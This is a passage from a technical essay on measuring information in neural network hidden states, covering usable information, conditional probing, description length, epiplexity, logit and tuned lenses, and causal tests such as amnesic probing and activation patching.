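$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)\right],\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right].$$

Usable information is the improvement that the hidden state brings:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z).$$

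This measure is never negative, because optional ignorance always lets a reader ignore the hidden state, and it is zero when the hidden state and the label are independent. It is written with an arrow because, unlike Shannon's measure, it depends on direction. For example, a family of fast readers can extract much more about the product of two large primes from the primes than about the primes from the product.

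Shannon's mutual information and the variance explained by a linear regression are both special cases of usable information. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible reader, the best one outputs the true conditional probabilities, and usable information equals mutual information. For the second case, suppose the label is a number, and each reader predicts a bell curve of fixed variance 1/2, centred on a linear function of the hidden state. The log loss is then the squared error plus a constant, so usable information equals the explained variance, which is $R^2$ times the variance of the label.

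For an ordinary classification probe, the constant $b$ makes $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ equal to $H(Y)$, so usable information is the earlier lower bound on Shannon information for the best probe in the family. Usable information is not a lower bound for every family. If a numerical label is 0 or 1,000 with equal probability and a regression predicts it perfectly, the $R^2$ version gives 250,000, though the label has only 1 bit of entropy. Values from different families are therefore not on a common scale.

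### Why processing can add usable information

Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to show how the data processing inequality can fail for usable information. Suppose someone encrypts a text with RSA, a standard method, using a known public key. With unlimited computing power, one can recover the text from the encrypted version and the encrypted version from the text, so both have the same Shannon information about any label, such as the text's topic. But if $\mathcal V$ is a family of ordinary language-processing programs, the encrypted version has almost no usable information about the topic, and decrypting it adds a great deal.

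This example depends on RSA being hard to break, which nobody has proved. The three-layer network from earlier needs no such assumption. Its layers hold $(A,B)$, then $(A,B,A\text{ XOR }B)$, then $A$ AND $B$, and the label is $A$ XOR $B$. The layers have 1, 1 and 0.31 bits of Shannon information about the label. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of linear probes.

In layer 1, the log-odds that a linear probe gives to label 1 have the form $w_1A+w_2B+b$. The label is 1 half the time whether $A$ is 0 or 1, and the same goes for $B$, so changing either weight slightly from zero doesn't reduce the loss. The loss is a convex function of the weights, so larger changes don't reduce it either. The best probe therefore assigns each label a probability of 50% for every input, which gives a loss of 1 bit and usable information of 0. In layer 2, a probe can put a large weight on the third coordinate, and as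 the weight grows the loss approaches zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. Layer 3 has a single coordinate with two values, and a linear probe can assign any probability to label 1 for each value, so it extracts the full 0.31 bits. Usable information thus rises from 0 to 1 bit and then falls to 0.31 bits, although Shannon information never rises from one layer to the next.

Layer 1 would look different if the measure were accuracy rather than log loss, because a linear rule can be right 75% of the time there by guessing 1 unless both bits are 0. The rule is wrong only on the input 11, but its weighted sum is largest there, so it is most confident when it is wrong, and log loss penalises confident errors heavily.

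Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) remark in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that Xu and colleagues do not explicitly prove that usable information can violate the data processing inequality. The step from layer 1 to layer 2 is enough to prove it. The usual argument for the inequality depends on which readers are allowed. If $t$ is a processing step and $f$ reads its output, then applying $t$ and then $f$ is a way of reading the original state. An unrestricted family includes this combined reader, so the original state never has less usable information than the processed one. The linear family includes it only if $t$ is linear. A rotation or any other purely linear layer therefore cannot raise the information usable by linear probes, but a nonlinear step such as ReLU can. This fits where Alain and Bengio saw the largest gain.

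Usable information can also differ between cases with equal Shannon information. Xu and colleagues generated 20-frame videos of two moving digits whose motion followed fixed rules, so every pair of frames shared the same amount of Shannon information. They let $\mathcal V$ be a type of neural network that predicts images pixel by pixel. Usable information then varied with the distance between frames, though irregularly, and it was enough to recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

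### Estimating usable information from samples

Xu and colleagues also prove that a finite sample is enough to estimate usable information, provided the family is not too flexible. Suppose every log-probability that the readers assign lies between $-B$ and $B$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the estimate $\hat I_{\mathcal V}$ from $N$ labelled examples satisfies

$$\left|I_{\mathcal V}-\hat I_{\mathcal V}\right|\le 4\,\mathfrak R_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

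The Rademacher complexity, $\mathfrak R_N$, measures how well the family can fit random noise on $N$ examples, and for common families it shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. With 100,000 examples, $B=5$ and 98% confidence, the second term is about 0.1 bits. The guarantee is loose, but for linear predictions of a numerical target it depends on the lengths of the vectors, not their number of dimensions. For Shannon information, by contrast, the number of samples Goldfeld and colleagues needed grew exponentially with the number of units.

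The guarantee assumes that training finds the best reader in the family. This is realistic for linear probes, because their training is a convex problem with no inferior local optima. Training a neural network probe can get stuck in such optima, so a poor score may reflect poor training.

### Usable information in single examples

Usable information is an average over a population, but researchers often want to know about one input. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) proposed a pointwise version. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) restate it in *Data Checklist*, where they use it to audit datasets. For an input $x$ with label $y$,

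$$\mathrm{PVI}(x\to y)=-\log_2 g[\varnothing](y)+\log_2 g'[x](y),$$

where $g$ is the best reader without the input and $g'$ the best reader with it. The average over the population is the usable information. Suppose two labels are equally common, so that $g$ gives each 50%. If $g'$ gives the true label 90%, the pointwise value is 0.85 bits. If it gives the true label only 10%, the value is −2.32 bits, because seeing the input has made the prediction worse. Single values can be negative even though the average can't.

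Zhang and colleagues applied the measure to texts rather than hidden states, but their results show how it can help identify what a reader relies on. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The language model T5 extracted 0.969 bits about the answer from the full pairs. When Zhang and colleagues masked every word that the two sentences did not share, T5 still extracted 0.289 bits. About 30% of the usable information was therefore available from word overlap, which should not determine whether one sentence follows from another. A probe trained on hidden states can also score well by using such a shortcut.

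### Conditioning on a baseline

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different weakness. Researchers usually compare a probe on a layer with a probe on a baseline, such as word vectors that ignore context, and report the difference. Suppose a layer encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "run". Most words are unambiguous, so the probe on the word vectors would score higher than the probe on the layer. The difference would suggest that the layer adds nothing, although it holds exactly the information that the word vectors lack.

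Their remedy is to give the probe both. If $E$ is the word vector and $Z$ the hidden state, they train one probe on $E$ and $Z$ joined together and another on $E$ joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in loss estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y\mid E)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid E)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid E,Z),$$

which is what the hidden state adds for a reader that already has the word vector. With linear probes on the two contextual layers of ELMo, Hewitt and colleagues obtained these values in bits:

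| Property | Layer 1 minus baseline | Layer 2 minus baseline | Layer 1 given baseline | Layer 2 given baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, the first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 or less. Much of that lead came from the first layer retaining more of what a probe could already extract from the word vectors. These differences are small, though, and the sentiment row gives a rough idea of the estimation error. The drop there from 0.18 to 0.17 must be error, because adding the word vector to the probe's input can't reduce what the probe extracts, so in theory the conditional value is never below the plain difference.

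The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer. The usual comparison showed part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. After conditioning on the word vectors, this information stayed available much deeper into the network, and only the part those vectors already supplied declined. Conditioning reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels and changed nothing for named entities and sentiment. A falling probe curve can therefore mean that later layers lose information available from the word itself but keep information derived from its context.

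### The choice of family

The main objection to usable information is that its value depends on which family someone chooses. In the three-layer example, layer 1 holds 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for a small neural network, and nothing in the layer determines which value to report.

This dependence matters when some developers try to make a system fair by training its hidden states so that a second network cannot predict a person's race or gender from them. Xu and colleagues trained hidden states this way against several families of neural networks on three datasets, then tested how much each family could extract from states trained against the others. A family could usually extract more from those states than from states trained against itself, so hiding an attribute from one kind of reader was poor evidence that it was hidden from another.

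Hewitt and colleagues accept that the result depends on the family of probes, and they treat the family as a hypothesis about how the network stores a property. They cite Hewitt and Manning (2019), who proposed that the distance between two words in a sentence's syntax tree corresponds to the squared distance between their vectors after a linear transformation. If a probe restricted to that form succeeds, it shows that the tree is present in a simple geometrical form, which is a stronger finding than that a large network can compute the tree from the vectors. Choosing the linear family out of habit has no such justification, and Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, call restrictions of this kind arbitrary.

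Hewitt and Liang (2019) tried to judge probes by how well they also learned control tasks, in which each word gets a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can only learn such tags by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and a low value means that the probe could have reached its score by memorising. In ELMo, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at tagging parts of speech, but probes on the second were more selective. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the first layer made the word itself easier to identify, which helps with both tasks, and the conditional values above support this explanation.

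Selectivity is a useful warning about a particular probe, but it doesn't measure what a layer holds. Memorising tags is different from extracting a property, and a probe that could do both might still be extracting the property.

Voita and Titov (2020) proposed counting the cost of the probe along with its errors. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, including whatever it takes to specify the probe. In one version, the sender transmits the labels one at a time, and both parties retrain the same probe after each label. If $q_{n-1}$ is the probe after $n-1$ labels, the total cost is

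$$L=\sum_{n=1}^{N}-\log_2 q_{n-1}(y_n\mid z_n).$$

A layer from which a probe learns quickly has a short description length. Suppose that probes on two layers both start at a loss of 1 bit per label and end at 0.1, so their usable information is equal. The loss drops after 1,000 examples on the first layer and after 50,000 on the second. The second layer's description length is then about 44,000 bits longer. According to Hewitt and colleagues, Voita and Titov found that the exact form of the probe mattered less with this measure. The measure still requires a family of probes, and it grows with the dataset, so layers should only be compared at equal dataset sizes.

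Pimentel and Cotterell limit the data instead of the family. They treat the probe as an agent that starts with prior beliefs, sees a given number of examples, and then predicts. They call the information it gains from the hidden state Bayesian mutual information. As the data grow, this quantity approaches Shannon's value if the agent's family contains the true probabilities, and V-information if it does not. They plotted it for dataset sizes from one example to a full collection of annotated sentences, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. With very few examples, BERT and similar models gave negative values for dependency labels because their long vectors let the probe overfit, while the shorter fastText vectors still helped. With more data, even a random vector for each word came close to fastText, since any fixed vector identifies the word. The ranking of two representations can therefore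 depend on how many labelled examples a researcher has.

### Which reader measures what

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) proposed a less arbitrary way to choose the family. They argue that a probe used to measure how much information a component of the network could extract from the hidden states it receives should have exactly the same form as that component. They built a probe in the form of an attention head and found that it could mostly recover a sentence's syntax tree from the hidden states of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. This shows that attention heads in these models could extract the syntax but, as the paper notes, not whether they do.

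Different readers can disagree even when all of them work perfectly. In the three-layer example, in bits:

| Layer | Shannon information | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer | Network's own later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 × 0.31 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

In the last column, the later layers are frozen and a linear probe reads their output. The value is 0.31 bits in every row, because the later layers turn each of these states into $A$ AND $B$ before the probe reads it. This column therefore measures the information that survives to the end of the network. To measure what the later layers could have extracted, one has to retrain them, as Choi and colleagues did with their speech model.

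The probe with a hidden layer can compute XOR itself, so it doesn't distinguish a layer that has already computed the answer from one that has only kept the inputs. As probes get larger, their scores approach Shannon's values and become less useful for the same reason. The linear probe shows whether the answer is available in a simple form, so it is a good stand-in for the output map, which is also linear.

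One can also apply the output map itself to a middle layer. All hidden states in a transformer have the same length, so the output map can take a hidden state from any layer and return a score for every token. The pseudonymous author nostalgebraist introduced this technique, called the logit lens, in a 2020 blog post. It isn't trained, so it can't learn anything from the labels. But a single fixed reader can't ignore its input, so its predictions can be worse than those based on the label frequencies alone. A bad result is therefore little evidence about what the layer holds.

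Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, and the output map uses the first to choose between YES and NO. If a middle layer stores the answer in the second coordinate and a later layer moves it to the first, a linear probe on the middle layer can recover the answer perfectly, but the logit lens can't recover it at all.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) designed the tuned lens to correct for such differences in format. For each layer, they train a matrix and a constant vector that transform the hidden state before it reaches the output map. In the example, the matrix would swap the two coordinates. They train the lens to match the model's own final output, not the correct answer. If the model is going to answer wrongly, a perfect tuned lens produces the same wrong answer from the middle layer, while a linear probe trained on correct labels might find the right one there. The tuned lens therefore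 measures how far the model's eventual prediction is already available, whereas the probe, which may be equally simple, measures this for the correct answer.

### What remains of Shannon's inequality

Computation can create usable information without contradicting Shannon's theorem, although Xu and colleagues describe this as "invalidating the famous data processing inequality". The theorem compares the best possible reader before a processing step with the best possible reader after it, whereas usable information is measured with the same limited reader both times. Zhang and colleagues state that processing adds no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

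Pimentel and Cotterell's counterexample is consistent with this. An agent wants to predict a yes/no label from a random count. The chance of "yes" depends on how far the count lies above its long-run mean, and the agent knows the rule but not the mean. If someone subtracts the true mean from the count, the agent can apply the rule directly and predicts better. Subtraction is reversible, so the Shannon information stays the same. Pimentel and Cotterell also prove that, under a mild assumption about the agent's beliefs, the agent can never extract more than the Shannon information.

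In a blog essay, lydianottingham, who has no training in the field, accepts these facts but objects to how the information is counted, arguing that information enters through the choice of the processing function. Whoever subtracts the true mean has to know it, and the agent doesn't. Someone who decrypts a message by brute force needs outside knowledge of the language to tell the plain text from gibberish. A network's layers are trained on far more data than the inputs in the equations.

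The objection is right about the subtracted mean, and it is a fair point about trained networks, whose weights do hold information from their training data. But it doesn't cover every case, because computation alone can make information more usable. In RSA, the public key determines the private key, so a reader with unlimited computing power could work out how to decrypt a message without having to recognise the plain text. In Alain and Bengio's digit network, the layers that cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% had random weights, which held no information about digits, although people had designed the network's layout with images in mind.

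### Epiplexity

The essay does correctly point out that V-information is defined by the best reader in the family and leaves out the work of finding that reader. Finzi and colleagues make the same criticism. A time limit on the readers restricts how long they take to make a prediction, but not how long they take to train, so finding the best reader may require more data or computing power than anyone has.

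Their alternative considers every program $P$ that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and picks the one with the lowest total cost,

$$P^\star=\arg\min_{P}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\},$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, and its expected loss is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. In practice, Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and include the training time in the limit.

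Both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity can rise when a deterministic program processes data. A good pseudorandom generator might stretch a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, but for an observer who can't break the generator, it has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy. It has almost no epiplexity, because the observer can find no pattern in it. Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict the outcome of 48 steps of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly updates by a simple rule. One rule gave outcomes that the models learned quickly, with little of either quantity. A second gave outcomes that looked entirely random, with high time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity. A third gave a mixture, and the models kept learning new structure as training went on.

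V-information corresponds to the loss but has no counterpart to the length of the program, so epiplexity would add something to the comparison of layers. The area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. In the earlier example of two layers with equal usable information, this estimate is about 900 bits for the probe that needed 1,000 examples and 45,000 bits for the one that needed 50,000. The second probe had to learn far more to predict equally well, which suggests that its layer had left more of the computation to the probe. Finzi and colleagues warn that this estimate is not rigorous, and their experiments compare datasets, such as text, chess games and images, rather than the layers of a network.

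## The view that information is what the model itself uses

On the third view, information counts only if the network uses it, meaning that changing the information in the hidden state changes what the network computes or outputs. The ideal reader and the probe are both outside the network. A researcher trains the probe after the network is finished, and the network would give the same outputs without it. Those outputs depend on what the network's later layers do with a hidden state, and the later layers may not use a property that a probe predicts perfectly.

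In the three-layer example, two networks can have the same hidden states but use different information. Let $X$ stand for $A$ XOR $B$, so that layer 2 holds $(A, B, X)$ and layer 3 holds $A$ AND $B$. One network could compute layer 3 by checking whether $A + B = 2$, without reading $X$. Another could compute $(A + B - X)/2$, which is also 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Because the two networks have the same hidden states on every input, their Shannon information and usable information are also the same at every layer. But only the second network uses $X$. If someone sets $X$ to 0 in every layer-2 state, the first network's output doesn't change, while the second network outputs 1/2 whenever the bits differ.

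### Encoded, decodable and used

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define the three notions side by side. A property $M$ is encoded if its mutual information with the representation exceeds some threshold, and decodable if a reader in a stated family predicts it with a low enough loss. A classifier $f$ with input $O$ uses $M$ if, for some two values $m_1$ and $m_2$,

$$P\big(f(O)\mid do(M=m_1)\big)\neq P\big(f(O)\mid do(M=m_2)\big).$$

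The "do" notation comes from causal inference and means that someone sets $M$ to a value, rather than selecting inputs where $M$ already has that value. Selecting inputs isn't enough, because $M$ may vary together with whatever the network really uses. Probes have the same problem. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may be detecting frequency.

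Su and Zhang prove that decodability doesn't imply use with an example in which the hidden state is $(M, Z)$, $Z$ is independent of $M$, and the classifier outputs the sign of $Z$. A probe can read $M$ exactly, but changing $M$ doesn't affect the output. Their definition of use concerns changes to $M$ in the world, such as the speed of a simulated drone, so it doesn't identify the layer through which the output depends on $M$. Researchers look for that layer by changing the hidden states themselves.

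Neuroscientists faced this problem before anyone probed a language model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter standard, which goes back to Parker and Newsome. Under this standard, neural activity counts as a perceptual representation only if manipulating it alters perceptual judgements and preventing it impairs perception. The motion area MT meets the first condition, since interventions there change monkeys' decisions about which way a field of dots is moving. The fusiform face area meets both, since stimulating it produces face-like percepts and damage to it impairs face recognition.

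Baker and colleagues sort ideas of representation in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels, which correspond closely to the three views of information here. At the first level, any state that depends statistically on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The second level requires information that is relevant to a goal or in a usable format. The retina's output is not in a usable format for identifying the object someone is looking at, because the brain has to process it much further. The third level requires that the system actually use the information. Some philosophers use the word "representation" only at this level, and some also require that a history of selection explain why the state has its role.

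Baker and colleagues do not treat the third level as the correct one, and it has gaps. Experiments on frogs identified neural activity that supports catching prey, but researchers still debate exactly what that activity represents. A system can also use information badly. For example, a person wearing prism glasses reaches to the side of an object, although their visual system still has the information needed to locate it.

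### Properties that the task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which verb tense was useless. As in SNLI, the task was to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in this set, it could not help a network choose an answer. They also trained the same networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then probed both versions for tense.

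For a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the words, the probe identified the tense correctly 82.9% of the time when the network had been trained on mixed tenses, and 82.8% when it had been trained on the past tense alone. Guessing would give 50%. Ravichander and colleagues repeated this with the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. Across four kinds of network and all three properties, the probe's accuracy on the two versions differed by at most 2.6 points.

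Much of the probes' success came from word vectors that the networks had inherited from earlier training. When the word vectors started out random, the tense probe's score on the averaging network fell from 82% to 61%. But the scores stayed above 50%, and they were still about the same whether or not the property could help with the task. Ravichander and colleagues also tested networks on whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, after inserting the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well but had lower probe scores, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

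In a transformer, attention can produce the same effect. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) probed language models for signs that they plan rhymes, and found that the hidden state at a line break predicted the rhyme unusually well. The paper warns that this position may attend strongly to the earlier rhyme word, in which case its hidden state would encode the rhyme even if no later computation used it.

These results show that a network can encode a property for reasons unrelated to its task. The property may still affect the output, even if it doesn't help with the task. Testing whether it does requires an intervention.

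### Removing a property from the hidden state

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's hidden states and measured how well BERT could still predict words. They used a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Subtract from each hidden state the part that this classifier reads.
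3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it scores within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the cleaned hidden states to the rest of the network and compare its predictions with the original ones.

Any damage to a hidden state could make the predictions worse, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions. In the first experiment, they removed directions from BERT's final hidden states, which have 768 dimensions. The input included the word BERT was predicting, and BERT's accuracy was 94% before they removed anything.

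| Property | Directions removed | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) | Word accuracy after removing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
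| Start of phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Removing part-of-speech information clearly hurt word prediction. Removing phrase boundaries slightly improved it, although a probe could predict them far better than guessing. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of removal ($p = 0.87$). Six properties are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship, and Elazar and colleagues caution that the effects are hard to compare when the method removes 22 directions for one property and 738 for another. The phrase boundary result is better evidence that a model may not use information a probe can decode, because a single counterexample is enough to show this.

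When BERT had to predict a hidden word from its context, removing information about coarse part of speech reduced its accuracy most on grammatical words. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Some predictions changed from "and" and "of" to words like "rotate" and "say". In this setting, removal hurt predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, whereas probes could extract part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. The layer where a probe does best is therefore not always the layer where the network relies most on the property.

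*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. It ranks these features by how closely they align with a probe and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's output far more often than deleting the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe. So a probe's score can come from both features that the model uses and features that it doesn't.

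### Replacing one run's state with another's

Activation patching replaces a hidden state instead of deleting part of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the standard version. A researcher runs the network on a clean input and stores its hidden states, then runs it on a corrupted input that lacks the relevant information but is otherwise as similar as possible. The researcher then runs the corrupted input again, but replaces one hidden state with its stored clean version and lets the later layers continue. The researcher usually measures the effect on an answer margin. If the margin moves back towards its clean value, the network uses something in that hidden state to produce the answer.

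*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares patching with probing in a vision transformer that counts black shapes in an image. The model has 12 layers and divides the image into squares, each with its own token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the others, and its final hidden state goes to the classifier. The clean image contains two objects, A and B, and the corrupted image contains only A.

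In the early layers, copying B's hidden state into the empty square changed the answer from 1 to 2, as expected. In the middle layers, Huang and Chang copied the hidden state of A, which is present in both images, from the image with two objects into the image with one. This also changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it in the other direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. By then, A's hidden state must have contained information about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes for the count did poorly on object tokens in these layers. They passed 90% accuracy only in the final layers, where patching the object tokens no longer had an effect. For the CLS token, probes passed 90% in the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang confirmed the pattern on 20 pairs of images.

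Part of this result follows from the design of the model. After the last layer, the classifier reads only the CLS token, so the object tokens there cannot affect the answer. The middle layers are more informative. When the clean image had three objects and the corrupted one had only a rectangle, copying the rectangle's hidden state from the clean run into the corrupted run raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. This suggests that object tokens carry rough information about the count, which would explain how they can change the answer even though probes do poorly on them. The probes may also underestimate the information in these tokens, because Huang and Chang trained them on about 750 images, while each hidden state has 768 numbers. They call their account of the mechanism preliminary.

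### Conserved quantities in learned dynamics models

A frictionless pendulum keeps the same total energy as it swings. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next position and speed from its current ones, and a linear probe recovered the energy from its hidden layer with an $R^2$ of 1.00. To test whether the network used the energy, they swapped information between inputs along the probe's direction alone. If $\hat u$ is that direction, scaled to length one, $h(s)$ the hidden state for input $s$, and $s'$ another input, the edited hidden state is

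$$h' = h(s) + \hat u\,\big(\hat u\cdot h(s') - \hat u\cdot h(s)\big).$$

The edited state reads as having the other input's energy, while everything at right angles to $\hat u$ stays the same. Liao and Cao then correlated the change in the network's prediction with the difference in energy between the two inputs. They report a correlation of −0.01, and that the swap changed the prediction no more than a swap along a random direction. The second result is needed because a correlation near zero could hide an effect, for example if extra energy sped the pendulum up in whichever direction it was moving and the changes cancelled. A network that has the position and speed doesn't need the energy, which is a function of both. A 158-million-parameter model of fluid flow gave a similar result, with an $R^2$ of 0.92 for kinetic energy and a correlation of 0.06.

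When Liao and Cao trained a new output layer on the pendulum network's frozen hidden states to predict an equivalent of the energy, the same swap gave a correlation of 0.97. They conclude that the training objective determines whether a model uses a quantity. This half of the experiment is weaker evidence because the new layer is another reader trained to extract energy, so we would expect its output to follow a direction that encodes energy.

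They also compared twelve models on a task that a model could solve either with a conserved quantity or with a shortcut. Probes recovered the quantity from all twelve with an $R^2$ of 1.00, but on data where the shortcut no longer worked, six models were right 14% of the time and the other six were always right. Probe scores can therefore be identical in models that behave very differently. Liao and Cao also measured the gap between the correlation for a trained output layer and the correlation for the model's own output. The gap was −0.13 in the first group and +0.66 in the second, and across the twelve models it correlated with accuracy on the shifted data at $r = 0.97$. Any measure that separates two such distinct groups will give a correlation near 1, so this result is little evidence about intermediate cases. The gap is also hard to interpret, because they treat a large gap as a sign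 that the model uses the quantity in this task but as a sign that it doesn't in the pendulum. For a different quantity, linear momentum, they report a correlation of −1.02, which is impossible.

### Objections to interventions

Interventions can create hidden states that no real input would produce. In the three-layer example, setting $X$ to 0 when the bits differ gives states such as $(0, 1, 0)$. The two networks give different outputs only in such states. But a large network may respond to an unnatural state with computations that play no part in its ordinary behaviour. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of methods push hidden states away from their natural distribution, and that this can activate hidden circuits and make a false hypothesis look confirmed. It proposes penalising interventions that produce unnatural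 states, which helped the interventions work on unfamiliar data in synthetic tasks. Patching reduces the problem by using hidden states from real runs, though a natural state may still not fit the context it is patched into.

Removal can also destroy more than the target property. Removing dependency labels meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the removed labels back as extra inputs and retraining its output layer. Accuracy returned to 93% or more for the other five properties but only to 74% for dependency labels, so the method had removed other information along with those labels.

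Later methods change the hidden states less. For a property with two values, mean projection removes only the direction that joins the average hidden states of the two groups. In the three-layer example, the average layer-2 state is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ when $X$ is 0 and $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$ when it is 1, so mean projection removes the third coordinate and leaves $A$ and $B$ intact. LEACE, a related method, keeps the change to the hidden states as small as possible. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that both methods, unlike iterative nullspace projection, passed its control tests for collateral damage.

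All three methods remove only what a linear reader can extract, so the network may still have enough information to rebuild the property. In the example, a later layer could recompute $X$ from $A$ and $B$. Elazar and colleagues saw something similar in BERT. After they removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below their usual level.

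Backup pathways can completely hide the fact that a network uses some information. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a part of the mouse cortex that prepares movements. When researchers briefly silenced it in one hemisphere, the activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both hemispheres, it did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Either hemisphere could maintain the plan, so silencing only one made it look unnecessary. Similarly, when researchers disable an attention head in a language model, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs. The CLS token in the counting model may be similar, since attention could overwrite a patched count with new information from the object tokens.

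Redundancy also affected Liao and Cao's measurements. In networks trained to output the pendulum's energy, a probe's $R^2$ was 0.98 with both 16 and 64 hidden units, but the correlation after a swap fell from 0.70 with 16 units to 0.19 with 64. They attribute the fall to the larger network storing the energy along several directions, so that changing one leaves the others intact. They therefore treat their estimates of use as lower bounds. Researchers usually address redundancy by intervening on several components at once, as with the two hemispheres, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

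### What a null result shows

If an intervention changes nothing, the network did not need that information at that layer and position, for those inputs and that measure of its output. The network may normally use the information but have a backup for when it is disrupted. It may also have used the information in an earlier layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest this for phrase boundaries in BERT. Removing information about where phrases start from the final hidden states made no difference when the words were visible, but removing it from layers 5 and 7 made BERT somewhat worse at predicting hidden words.

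A positive result also has limits. It shows causal relevance, which Hu and colleagues distinguish from causal role. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues infer that sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect doesn't isolate what the region does. To establish a role, a researcher has to predict which later quantities should change and which should not.

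Some null results only reflect a weak experiment. Su and Zhang probed a vision model for a drone's speed towards or away from the camera and found a correlation of just 0.08. They calculated that, with so few independent flight programs, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.6 or larger. They also planted artificial signals of known strength in the hidden states. The probe detected signals aligned with the directions it read but missed those at right angles to them. Researchers can check an intervention method in a similar way by first applying it to information that the network is known to use.

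## Why middle layers often outperform the last layer

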